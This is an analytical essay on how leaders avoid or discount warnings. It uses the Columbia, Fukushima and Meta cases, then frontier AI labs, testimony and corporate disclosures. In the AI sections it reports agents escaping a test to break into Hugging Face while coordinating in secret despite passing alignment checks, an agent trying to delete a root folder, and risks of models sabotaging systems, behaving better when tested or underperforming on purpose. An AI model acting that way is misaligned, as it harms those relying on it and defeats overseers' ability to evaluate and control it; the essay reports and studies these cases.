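1. On 17 January, the head of the group that reviewed launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
2. On 21 January, a manager at NASA's main shuttle contractor asked Lambert Austin, who was responsible for making the shuttle's systems work together.
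3. The same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed an engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called several managers to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. They all said they had none, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the team that was assessing the damage, and she later said she had not known its members wanted pictures.

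According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

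Nor had anyone checked whether anything could be done about damage to the wing. If nothing could, the pictures were worthless on the standard economic account, and Ham was right to refuse them. When the Board later asked NASA to study the options, NASA found it could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, and Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February. The Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible, although it would have exposed four more astronauts to the same danger from foam. If a manager had put the chance of fatal damage at 1% and the chance of a successful rescue at 50%, looking at the wing would still have offered a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people, in return for some lost time on experiments.

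The rescue plan required managers to confirm the damage before the seventh day of the flight, the day Ham cancelled the request. Hale had received the first request on the second day but did not call the military until the seventh, and that delay may have mattered as much as the cancellation.

Ham knew that pictures were available and would have cost little, so her decision comes close to meeting both criteria for information avoidance. But her emails do not suggest that she was afraid of the subject. The day before the cancellation, she called NASA's earlier justification for flying despite foam loss "lousy". An hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was never dense enough to endanger a shuttle. Austin replied "NO" and explained how foam could destroy a shuttle. The Board concluded that Ham was thinking mainly about the next launch,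 which NASA would have to delay if foam turned out to be a serious problem.

The evidence of motivated discounting is stronger. Managers accepted an early assurance from an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who had done no analysis and was not an expert on the panels along the front of the wing, where the foam hit. They sought no second opinion, while worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

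### How foam strikes became normal

NASA's original design rules did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied a similar change in standards before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers came to accept damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and the Board found that the same thing had happened with foam:

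1. Foam hit a shuttle, which the design did not allow.
2. Engineers studied the damage, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it, and either made a temporary fix or accepted the risk.
3. That decision set a precedent, so engineers took later strikes as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.
4. Worse strikes that did not cause a disaster became part of the record of safe flights, which widened the range of damage that engineers considered acceptable.
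5. Managers gave the problem a lower official priority, and foam damage became a matter of routine maintenance.

In October 2002, two shuttle missions before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam from the external tank hit one of the boosters. Managers did not class the loss of foam as an anomaly, though they had done so for every other known loss from that part of the tank. They also postponed the deadline for finding the cause until after Columbia's flight. Presenters at a briefing for the next launch argued that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

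That record was much weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of those flights had not lost a large piece of foam from the same place. Investigators know of only six that had, including two that NASA missed at the time. If each loss had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance that all six shuttles would survive was still 0.9⁶, or 53%.

Normalisation can happen without any leader refusing to look. NASA's engineers saw the foam damage, discussed it in formal reviews and wrote down why they thought it was acceptable. Normalisation also doesn't require anyone to feel dread or hope, whereas Bénabou's model of collective denial does. A new manager with no stake in the earlier decisions would still inherit the official classification of the damage. A frontier lab could drift in the same way if its models broke a rule during testing but caused no visible harm after release, and staff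 came to expect the same behaviour from the next version.

### Other ways a warning can get lost

Columbia's managers also reversed the burden of proof. A contractor's manager told the damage-assessment team that NASA would request pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. When the Board later asked team members what "mandatory need" meant, most shrugged. A leader who sets a requirement like this may never have to turn down a request, because people give up before making one.

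Information also lost its uncertainty as it passed up to senior managers. The team used a computer model that predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. Engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage, but the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the debris the model had been tested on. The team's briefing took 40 minutes and emphasised the uncertainties. Ham's team then heard a three-minute summary, which mentioned a lot of uncertainty but concluded that the shuttle was safe. The minutes of that meeting did not mention the foam strike.

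Some engineers held back their own warnings. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not want to bypass his managers, so he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. Another engineer simulated a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few colleagues. Safety staff attended the meetings but raised few questions, and their offices depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding.

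An official conclusion can remove the reason to look again. Ham's team had already decided that the foam strike was harmless, so when NASA headquarters accepted a new offer of military pictures on 29 January, it did so only as a low priority, and nobody took any.

These mechanisms make it hard to apply the test of whether a person knew that information was available. Ham knew about the pictures, but she may not have known how much her engineers wanted them. The Board held her and other managers partly responsible for that, because they had not asked. It also warned that replacing individuals would not solve NASA's problems.

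### Fukushima and the request for another study

Executives at TEPCO, the company that owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, received an alarming tsunami estimate and asked for more research. In 2002, a government panel had concluded that a major earthquake anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast could cause a tsunami. In 2008, TEPCO staff used this assessment to estimate how high a tsunami could reach at the plant. Their estimate was up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

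Sakae Muto, a senior executive in TEPCO's nuclear division, had the estimate and decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the question further. TEPCO did not build defences against a wave of that size while it waited. In March 2011, a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

Muto was seeking information when he asked for another study, so his request was not information avoidance. He might honestly have doubted the method, because experts disagreed about the government's assessment. His request would look more like motivated discounting if TEPCO accepted low estimates without a second opinion.

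Waiting for a better estimate can also be expensive, even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose the chance of a tsunami high enough to flood the reactors was 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of one during a three-year study would be about 0.3%. A Japanese court later put the damage to TEPCO at about 13.3 trillion yen, so the expected cost of waiting would be about 40 billion yen. That would justify spending quite a lot on temporary protection, such as watertight doors, before settling the scientific argument.

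In 2012, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the Fukushima disaster was "profoundly man-made". Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. A later review from the International House of Japan (2026) notes that the inquiry also found a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* says TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they could interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. This would give the company a motive for strategic ignorance, but it does not show why Muto asked for the study.

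The courts have mostly sided with TEPCO's executives. Review commissions forced the prosecution of three of them for criminal negligence (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, 2020). A court acquitted all three in 2019 for lack of evidence. A higher court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, ruling that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size (Claims Journal, *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster*, 2023). In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

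Shareholders had more success at first. In July 2022, a Tokyo court found that four former executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami and ordered them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, then about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned that decision in June 2025, again because it considered the tsunami unforeseeable. According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, the court found that the data available at the time had given the executives no sense of urgency. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, called the ruling "logically flawed" and argued that nobody could be liable by this standard, because scientists still cannot predict earthquakes and tsunamis.

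Judges who considered the same estimate reached opposite conclusions, so we cannot rule out honest disagreement among the executives. But a court decides liability by whether the evidence was strong enough to oblige them to act, and a careful person might do more than the law requires. The executives' lack of urgency is also poor evidence that they weighed the estimate fairly, because people who discount an unwelcome estimate would feel little urgency about it. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. The same question would arise if a lab's staff estimated a small chance of catastrophe using a method that other experts disputed.

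### Meta's halted research

The evidence about Meta comes from one side of a lawsuit that US school districts brought against social media companies. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how leaving Meta's platforms affects people. According to court filings made public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Fast Company reported that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the findings.

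The filings quote staff who thought the results were sound. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

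Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report feeling better regardless of the platform's real effect. According to Legal Reader, Stone said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that they could not.

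The filings contain accusations of both concealment and avoidance. If Meta believed the findings and hid them, that was concealment, because it already had the information. The accusation of avoidance concerns the larger study that Meta never ran. Stone's objection is a good reason to distrust the pilot, but the pilot's failure left the original question unanswered. Researchers could, for example, have asked participants in advance how they expected to feel and checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. Such a study might also have given people suing Meta clearer evidence, which would be a motive for strategic ignorance.

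The best evidence for Stone's account would be a plan, written before the results came in, to run the larger study only if the problem of expectations was solved. It would also help to know whether Meta had dropped studies with the same flaw when their results were favourable to the company. The lawyers who wrote the filings had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging messages, so a few quotations are not enough to show how Meta usually treated its research.

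### Hindsight and the missing comparison

These cases attracted attention because something went wrong or someone sued. Critics can also object that the warnings before Columbia and Fukushima look much clearer once people know what followed. The Board partly accepted this objection, because several trouble-free flights had usually followed a foam strike, which gave engineers mixed signals. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared NASA's launches before the Challenger disaster to Russian roulette. The Board replied that this comparison works only in hindsight, because people playing Russian roulette know they might die, whereas NASA's staff thought each launch was safe.

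Looking only at disasters can also make competent managers seem careless. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real. Its managers investigate 100, including 5 of the real ones, and dismiss the other 900. Investigators will find that managers had dismissed a warning before each of the five disasters. But the managers investigated half of the real warnings and fewer than 10% of the false ones, so they were fairly good at telling them apart. Investigators cannot discover this unless they also look at the 895 false warnings the managers dismissed.

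A fair comparison group would include every warning of similar strength, whatever happened next. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then judge whether managers had looked for further information that was easy to get. The tornado researchers could do something similar because they had records of warnings with and without tornadoes. None of the inquiries into these three cases made a full comparison like this.

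The Board did make some partial comparisons. In December 1988, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander later said the shuttle looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. Atlantis had lost a tile and might not have survived without a thick metal plate that happened to be underneath. NASA had therefore inspected debris damage in orbit before, although this was easier on Atlantis than it would have been on Columbia, which had no robotic arm on its last flight. NASA had also halted launches, sometimes for months, to fix faults it considered more serious than foam.

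The Board also studied organisations that manage high risks well, including the US Navy's submarine programme. These cases show that better practices are possible, but choosing organisations for their success creates the opposite bias, because they may also have ignored warnings and been lucky.

Even a leader who took the Fukushima warning seriously might not have prevented the accident. CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a group critical of nuclear power, reported that Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable. The majority thought that a seawall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake.

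Hindsight bias is a stronger defence for TEPCO's executives than for Columbia's managers. Whether TEPCO should have acted in 2008 depends on how reliable the estimate seemed then, which is hard to judge now that we know a huge wave came. But Columbia's managers turned down pictures of the shuttle without asking the engineers assessing the damage or finding out what the cameras could do, which would have been a mistake even if the shuttle had landed safely.

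A frontier lab could build a fair comparison group from its own warnings. It would need to record each warning on arrival, along with which further checks were available, who declined them and why. Outside reviewers could later judge a random sample without knowing which warnings had turned out to be real.

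## Leaders of AI labs: conduct, documents and testimony

No published study appears to have measured information avoidance in the leaders of AI labs, for example by offering them a free test result and counting how many refuse it, or by tracking how often they open safety reports. The evidence consists of what labs have done, what they have published and what former employees have said about them. All of it is selective, because companies choose which results to release and the researchers who resign and testify are probably among the most alarmed.

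### Shorter tests, late reports and closed teams

Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to check its latest models for dangers, after allowing months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it balanced speed with thoroughness.

Cutting testing time can leave a lab ignorant of a flaw even if no one refuses to look. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves about once in every ten days of testing, and the lab puts the chance of the flaw at 10%. Five days of testing would miss the flaw 61% of the time, so a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 6%. Sixty days would miss it about 0.25% of the time, so a clean result should lower the estimate to below 0.1%. A leader who hears only that the model passed cannot tell which estimate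 applies.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, its leaders could have read the results before they were published, and the delay would be late disclosure rather than information avoidance.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had more to do, and OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

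OpenAI's leaders surely knew that longer tests would reveal more. But testing delays a release, and safety research uses chips that could train the next product. Competition explains both decisions well enough, and nothing in the public record shows that executives dreaded what the tests or the safety team might find. The case for information avoidance would be stronger if OpenAI had also dropped tests that needed little time or computing power.

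### The hearing in New York

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The speakers included three former employees of frontier labs. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, volunteered to testify. The council subpoenaed Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in an earlier year to warn about frontier labs. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

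The council also questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They could not put a number on the worst-case risk (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). They said their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were intensely focused on safety (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). SpaceXAI, Musk's company, sent nobody despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, plans to take the company to court.

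There is no accepted way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an honest employee might decline to estimate it. But Amodei and Musk have both given numbers in public. Policy staff may prefer to leave such numbers to the chief executive, particularly if their answers could come up in a lawsuit. Staff who stay silent out of legal caution may still be very well informed. SpaceXAI's absence also kept information from the council, but it doesn't show what the company's leaders are willing to read.

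The former employees have motives too. Umoh points out that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish to be forgiven. Their forecasts are therefore less useful here than their accounts of specific events, which other people could confirm or deny.

### Unchecked code and an unnoticed break-in

In *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." He said his last work at Anthropic was an effort to automate himself.

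Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers, among other dangers, sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considered sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considered sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though this would also depend on the models' goals and on how closely the company monitored them.

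If Coxon is right, the labs have moved towards the more dangerous of these situations. Anthropic had written that human review mattered, so its leaders can't say they were unaware of this. But they may have replaced some of that review with automatic monitoring, which the report also lists as a safeguard. A lab could easily measure how much AI-written code a person reads before the company uses it. Leaders who knew they could get this figure and chose not to would come close to meeting both criteria for avoidance. Coxon's testimony describes careless checking, which time pressure could explain as well as avoidance could.

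Kokotajlo described an incident in which AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He said the agents coordinated in secret despite "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", and that OpenAI took days to find out. He warned that the industry could easily mistake "duct tape that will fall off later" for a solution.

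During those days, OpenAI's leaders did not know there was any news of the break-in to avoid. This favours plain ignorance over avoidance, and OpenAI disclosed the incident afterwards. How the company treated the reassuring scores is a fairer test. If engineers would have re-examined a test that raised a surprising alarm, the break-in should have led them to re-examine the tests the agents had passed. Re-examining only the tests that raise alarms would be a sign of motivated discounting.

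### Google and the 25 pages

Turner's testimony concerned a contract. In early 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner feared that this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He used his holidays to write 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules, and experts in military and surveillance law gave him feedback. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, gives this account of what happened next:

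1. On 1 April, he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy executives evaluate it.
2. They did not reply. When Turner asked again a few days later, one of them referred him to more junior staff.
3. The junior staff seemed enthusiastic but told him that an answer would take months.
4. Turner went back to the executives, warned them that Google might sign sooner than that, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply to that message either.
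5. In late April, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

The executives knew about the proposal and could have read it in an hour or two, so limited attention is a weaker excuse than it would be for a long technical report, although senior people do leave messages unanswered for a few weeks. Strategic ignorance is also possible, because a favourable evaluation would have put on record that better terms were available, which would have been awkward for a company about to accept worse ones. But there is no evidence that anyone reasoned this way, and Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

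The proposal also offered Google another option and contained no findings about danger. Executives who had already decided to sign would have had little use for it. Competition could explain that decision. OpenAI had made its own deal with the department in February, and the government had threatened Anthropic with a damaging designation for refusing. Of the four tests, only the one about knowledge has a clear result here, and the case fits busy executives who had already decided better than it fits executives who avoided the proposal out of dread.

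An earlier episode in Turner's essay looks more like motivated discounting. Throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leadership would never sign such a deal. He circulated a memo with many citations arguing that it would, because Google had complied with the government in lower-stakes situations, held a large share of government contracts and had weakened its AI principles. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of them, and Google signed the deal.

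The managers seem to have accepted a comfortable forecast on little evidence while resisting an uncomfortable one that was well documented. But only Turner's side of these conversations is public, and employees whose warnings turn out to be wrong rarely publish essays about them. Some managers may also have had doubts they did not want to share with a colleague who was organising opposition to the deal.

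The contract itself may limit what Google learns in future. Turner argues that a company that allows every lawful use will not find out what the military does with its model, because nobody will tell it when the model has helped to choose a target. In his words, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility." Such a contract goes further than the laboratory games, in which people could choose whether to click a button and find out, because it does not give the company that option.

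The government demanded the terms, so Google's ignorance may be a side effect of them rather than willful. Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its leaders do sometimes look at a use and reject it. We would learn more by finding out whether Google asked for regular reports on how the military used its model, and whether it would have accepted them if offered. Turner's dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so we can infer little from it about how Google treats evidence that its models might escape human control.

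### Tests the labs run on themselves

People who want to avoid bad news do not usually pay others to look for it. Frontier labs employ teams to find out whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising them, and they publish many of the results. In its February report, Anthropic assessed all its models together, including those it uses only internally, and rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

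| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
| AI helps individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps better-funded groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

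For each risk, Anthropic set out to estimate how much danger its own systems add to that from other companies, and how much danger there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Without the second estimate, a company could call its own contribution small even if the industry as a whole was heading for disaster.

Anthropic also considered how its own evidence might mislead it. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Listing the weaknesses of a reassuring result is the opposite of motivated discounting, at least if the company takes those weaknesses seriously when it sets the rating.

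All four ratings were favourable, however, and Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. The report shows that Anthropic looks for danger, but not how its leaders respond when they find it, since a company that avoided bad news could publish a report with the same ratings. It was also the first report under a new version of Anthropic's safety framework, which the company adopted the same month it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

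Disclosures of things that went wrong are better evidence. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which embarrassed the company and led some people to call for tighter regulation. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and the company published an account of them. Neither company had anything obvious to gain from these disclosures, although OpenAI might have struggled to keep an attack on another company secret.

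We still can't calculate what share of their unfavourable results labs disclose, because nobody outside the labs knows the total. If a lab found 20 serious problems and published 10, readers would see only those 10 and might think the lab very open. Outside evaluators with regular access could count the unpublished problems too.

### Asking for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind, and he gave two reasons. He said AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a large group of agents had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

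Amodei urged every frontier lab to act as if the break-in had happened to them, noting that it would be easy to dismiss because no one was hurt, or to treat as one company's failure. NASA's managers, by contrast, had dismissed foam strikes that caused no disaster. Amodei's response is some of the clearest public evidence of a lab leader taking bad news seriously, although his change of mind also suited his company, which was ahead in the AI race.

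Coxon's resignation had drawn worldwide attention only days earlier, and Altman and Musk also came out in favour of slowing down soon afterwards, as Izaguirre reports. Public pressure may therefore have affected when the leaders spoke, and perhaps what they said. But the events Amodei cites took place in the summer, before Coxon resigned.

Amodei also said he would use the extra time to study dangerous behavior in AI models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly, and he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. In the terms of the standard account, he believes that the value of information has risen, which someone who preferred not to have the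 information would be unlikely to argue.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November. He also proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

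The difference in how Anthropic handled these steps fits the race explanation. It acted alone on admitting evaluators, which produces information and puts it at little competitive disadvantage, but made slowing down conditional on its competitors doing the same. A leader who dreaded bad news would more likely have done the opposite, or at least kept evaluators out until everyone else had let them in. Umoh reports that Altman made a similar case for pacing in his September interview, but we would learn more from whether OpenAI is willing to accept evaluators before it has to.

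In their July letter, the employees asked for the same kind of limit, with ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune reported. Labs and US policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios. A leader with these concerns would have reason to want a binding agreement and no need to avoid the evidence of danger.

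In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is admirable, but acting on it would end Anthropic's main business, so evidence that AI can't be built safely would be about the most unwelcome news the company could receive. The promise would be easier to trust if Anthropic said in advance which findings would change its mind.

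The race between labs can explain why a lab does not slow down on its own, but not why it would leave an employee's proposal unanswered or fail to count how much of its code anyone checks. Answering proposals and keeping such counts take almost no time or money, so the race does not excuse a lab that neglects them.

### The charge that risk talk is a strategy

Some critics think the warnings themselves are a way of escaping scrutiny. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. The cigarette makers asked for more research to delay government action. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a frightening future so that governments will overlook existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and conclude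 that only the companies can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril points to March 2023, when Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. In a speech that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

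This sequence shows that the warnings may have helped the companies, but not that executives issued them for that reason. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it is more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan. A business strategy also doesn't explain warnings from employees who gave up their jobs.

The charge that leaders use catastrophe as a distraction is more useful as a prediction about which risks they will discuss. If it is right, they should talk freely about the distant future but resist evidence of harm from current products. Meta's dispute over Project Mercury fits that pattern only partly, because Meta's leaders have not been prominent in warning of extinction. Amodei's September essay fits it badly, since it cites recent incidents, including some at his own company, and proposes letting outsiders in to look for more.

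A leader avoiding information might show the same pattern, however, because distant risks are easier to live with than a specific problem in this year's product. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what leaders say in private, since a leader using the warnings as a strategy would be well informed about the current harms and one avoiding them would not. Karpf argues that companies racing for customers and investment should not be left to regulate themselves, however sincere their leaders are, and this objection holds in either case.

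### What experts disagree about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, to find out why experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

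Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could always turn off, and tended to want more powerful AI soon. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Asked to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

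The least concerned experts also knew least about the ideas used in safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that teaching people these concepts would be a good place to start.

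That could mean that unconcerned experts avoid reading that might worry them. But people also skip subjects they consider unimportant, and those who find the arguments convincing go on to learn the vocabulary. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. Only 10% of the people Field invited took part, and about ten participants were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so the differences between groups are rough estimates.

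The disagreement over existential risk is mostly about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into premises, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely differed over current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They differ over how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

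Leaders can therefore read every test result, weigh it fairly and still reach different conclusions, because no test of a current model can settle a forecast about a future one. The same uncertainty also makes motivated discounting easy, as it did in the experiments with electric shocks. Koçak and colleagues also state that they studied the reasons people give for their views, which may not be their actual reasons.

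Some well-informed outsiders take a position between the two camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they think will be slow. They would rather strengthen institutions and make society more resilient than assume that superintelligence is coming. A lab leader could hold this view without ignoring any evidence, but it would be hard to reconcile with a public estimate of a 25% chance of disaster.

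Honest disagreement is thus a good explanation for leaders who have always given low estimates of the risk. It explains less about Amodei or Musk, whose estimates are high. They may still disagree with particular warnings from their staff, but no public record shows whether they demand as much evidence for a reassurance as for an alarm.

### Developers who had not noticed

People can also neglect a risk because nobody has told them to look for it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. The developers were good at spotting risks that could make their product fail, such as errors that build up over many steps or an agent that breaks its rules. One agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything on a computer. The developers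 paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs.

Nine of the 35 developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have guidance or expertise, and one reported having "zero resources available". These developers do not meet the first test for avoidance. Guidance would probably help them, but would do little for someone who knew where to look and chose not to.

Other developers knew about a risk and put off dealing with it. Of the 35 developers, 22 said that safeguards added engineering costs, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's work or fell outside their role. One called regulatory concerns "not really my concern". That may only reflect an ordinary division of labour, although it sounds like strategic ignorance. Such a division becomes dangerous when people in the other teams or roles also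 think the risk is not their concern.

The developers' priorities also went against the pattern among patients, who seem to avoid information most when they think they can do nothing about it. Several gave a risk higher priority because they did not yet understand how to fix it, including one who put leaks of confidential data near the top. They gave risks lower priority when a fix looked easy or when they trusted the system, as with a developer who said that the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore".

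The interviews show that professionals don't automatically avoid problems they can't solve, especially when solving them is part of the job and a failure would be easy to trace to them. But IBM's developers are not frontier-lab leaders, and Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on such risks. An engineer who can't fix a data leak has a much smaller problem than a chief executive who suspects that nobody can control the company's next model.

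## Investors: what companies disclose and how markets respond

The head of a lab can ask the engineers what they found, but investors mostly depend on what the company publishes. Investors may therefore know little about a danger without having avoided information about it.

### What large companies publish about AI risk

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech measured how much the world's largest listed companies say about the dangers of AI. They took the 100 companies with the highest market value in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used an AI model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, after which people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no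 response.

Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Only two of the top 100 mentioned misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals of their designers or users. Both were among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of those 13 mentioned discrimination, which is a large difference even in such a small group.

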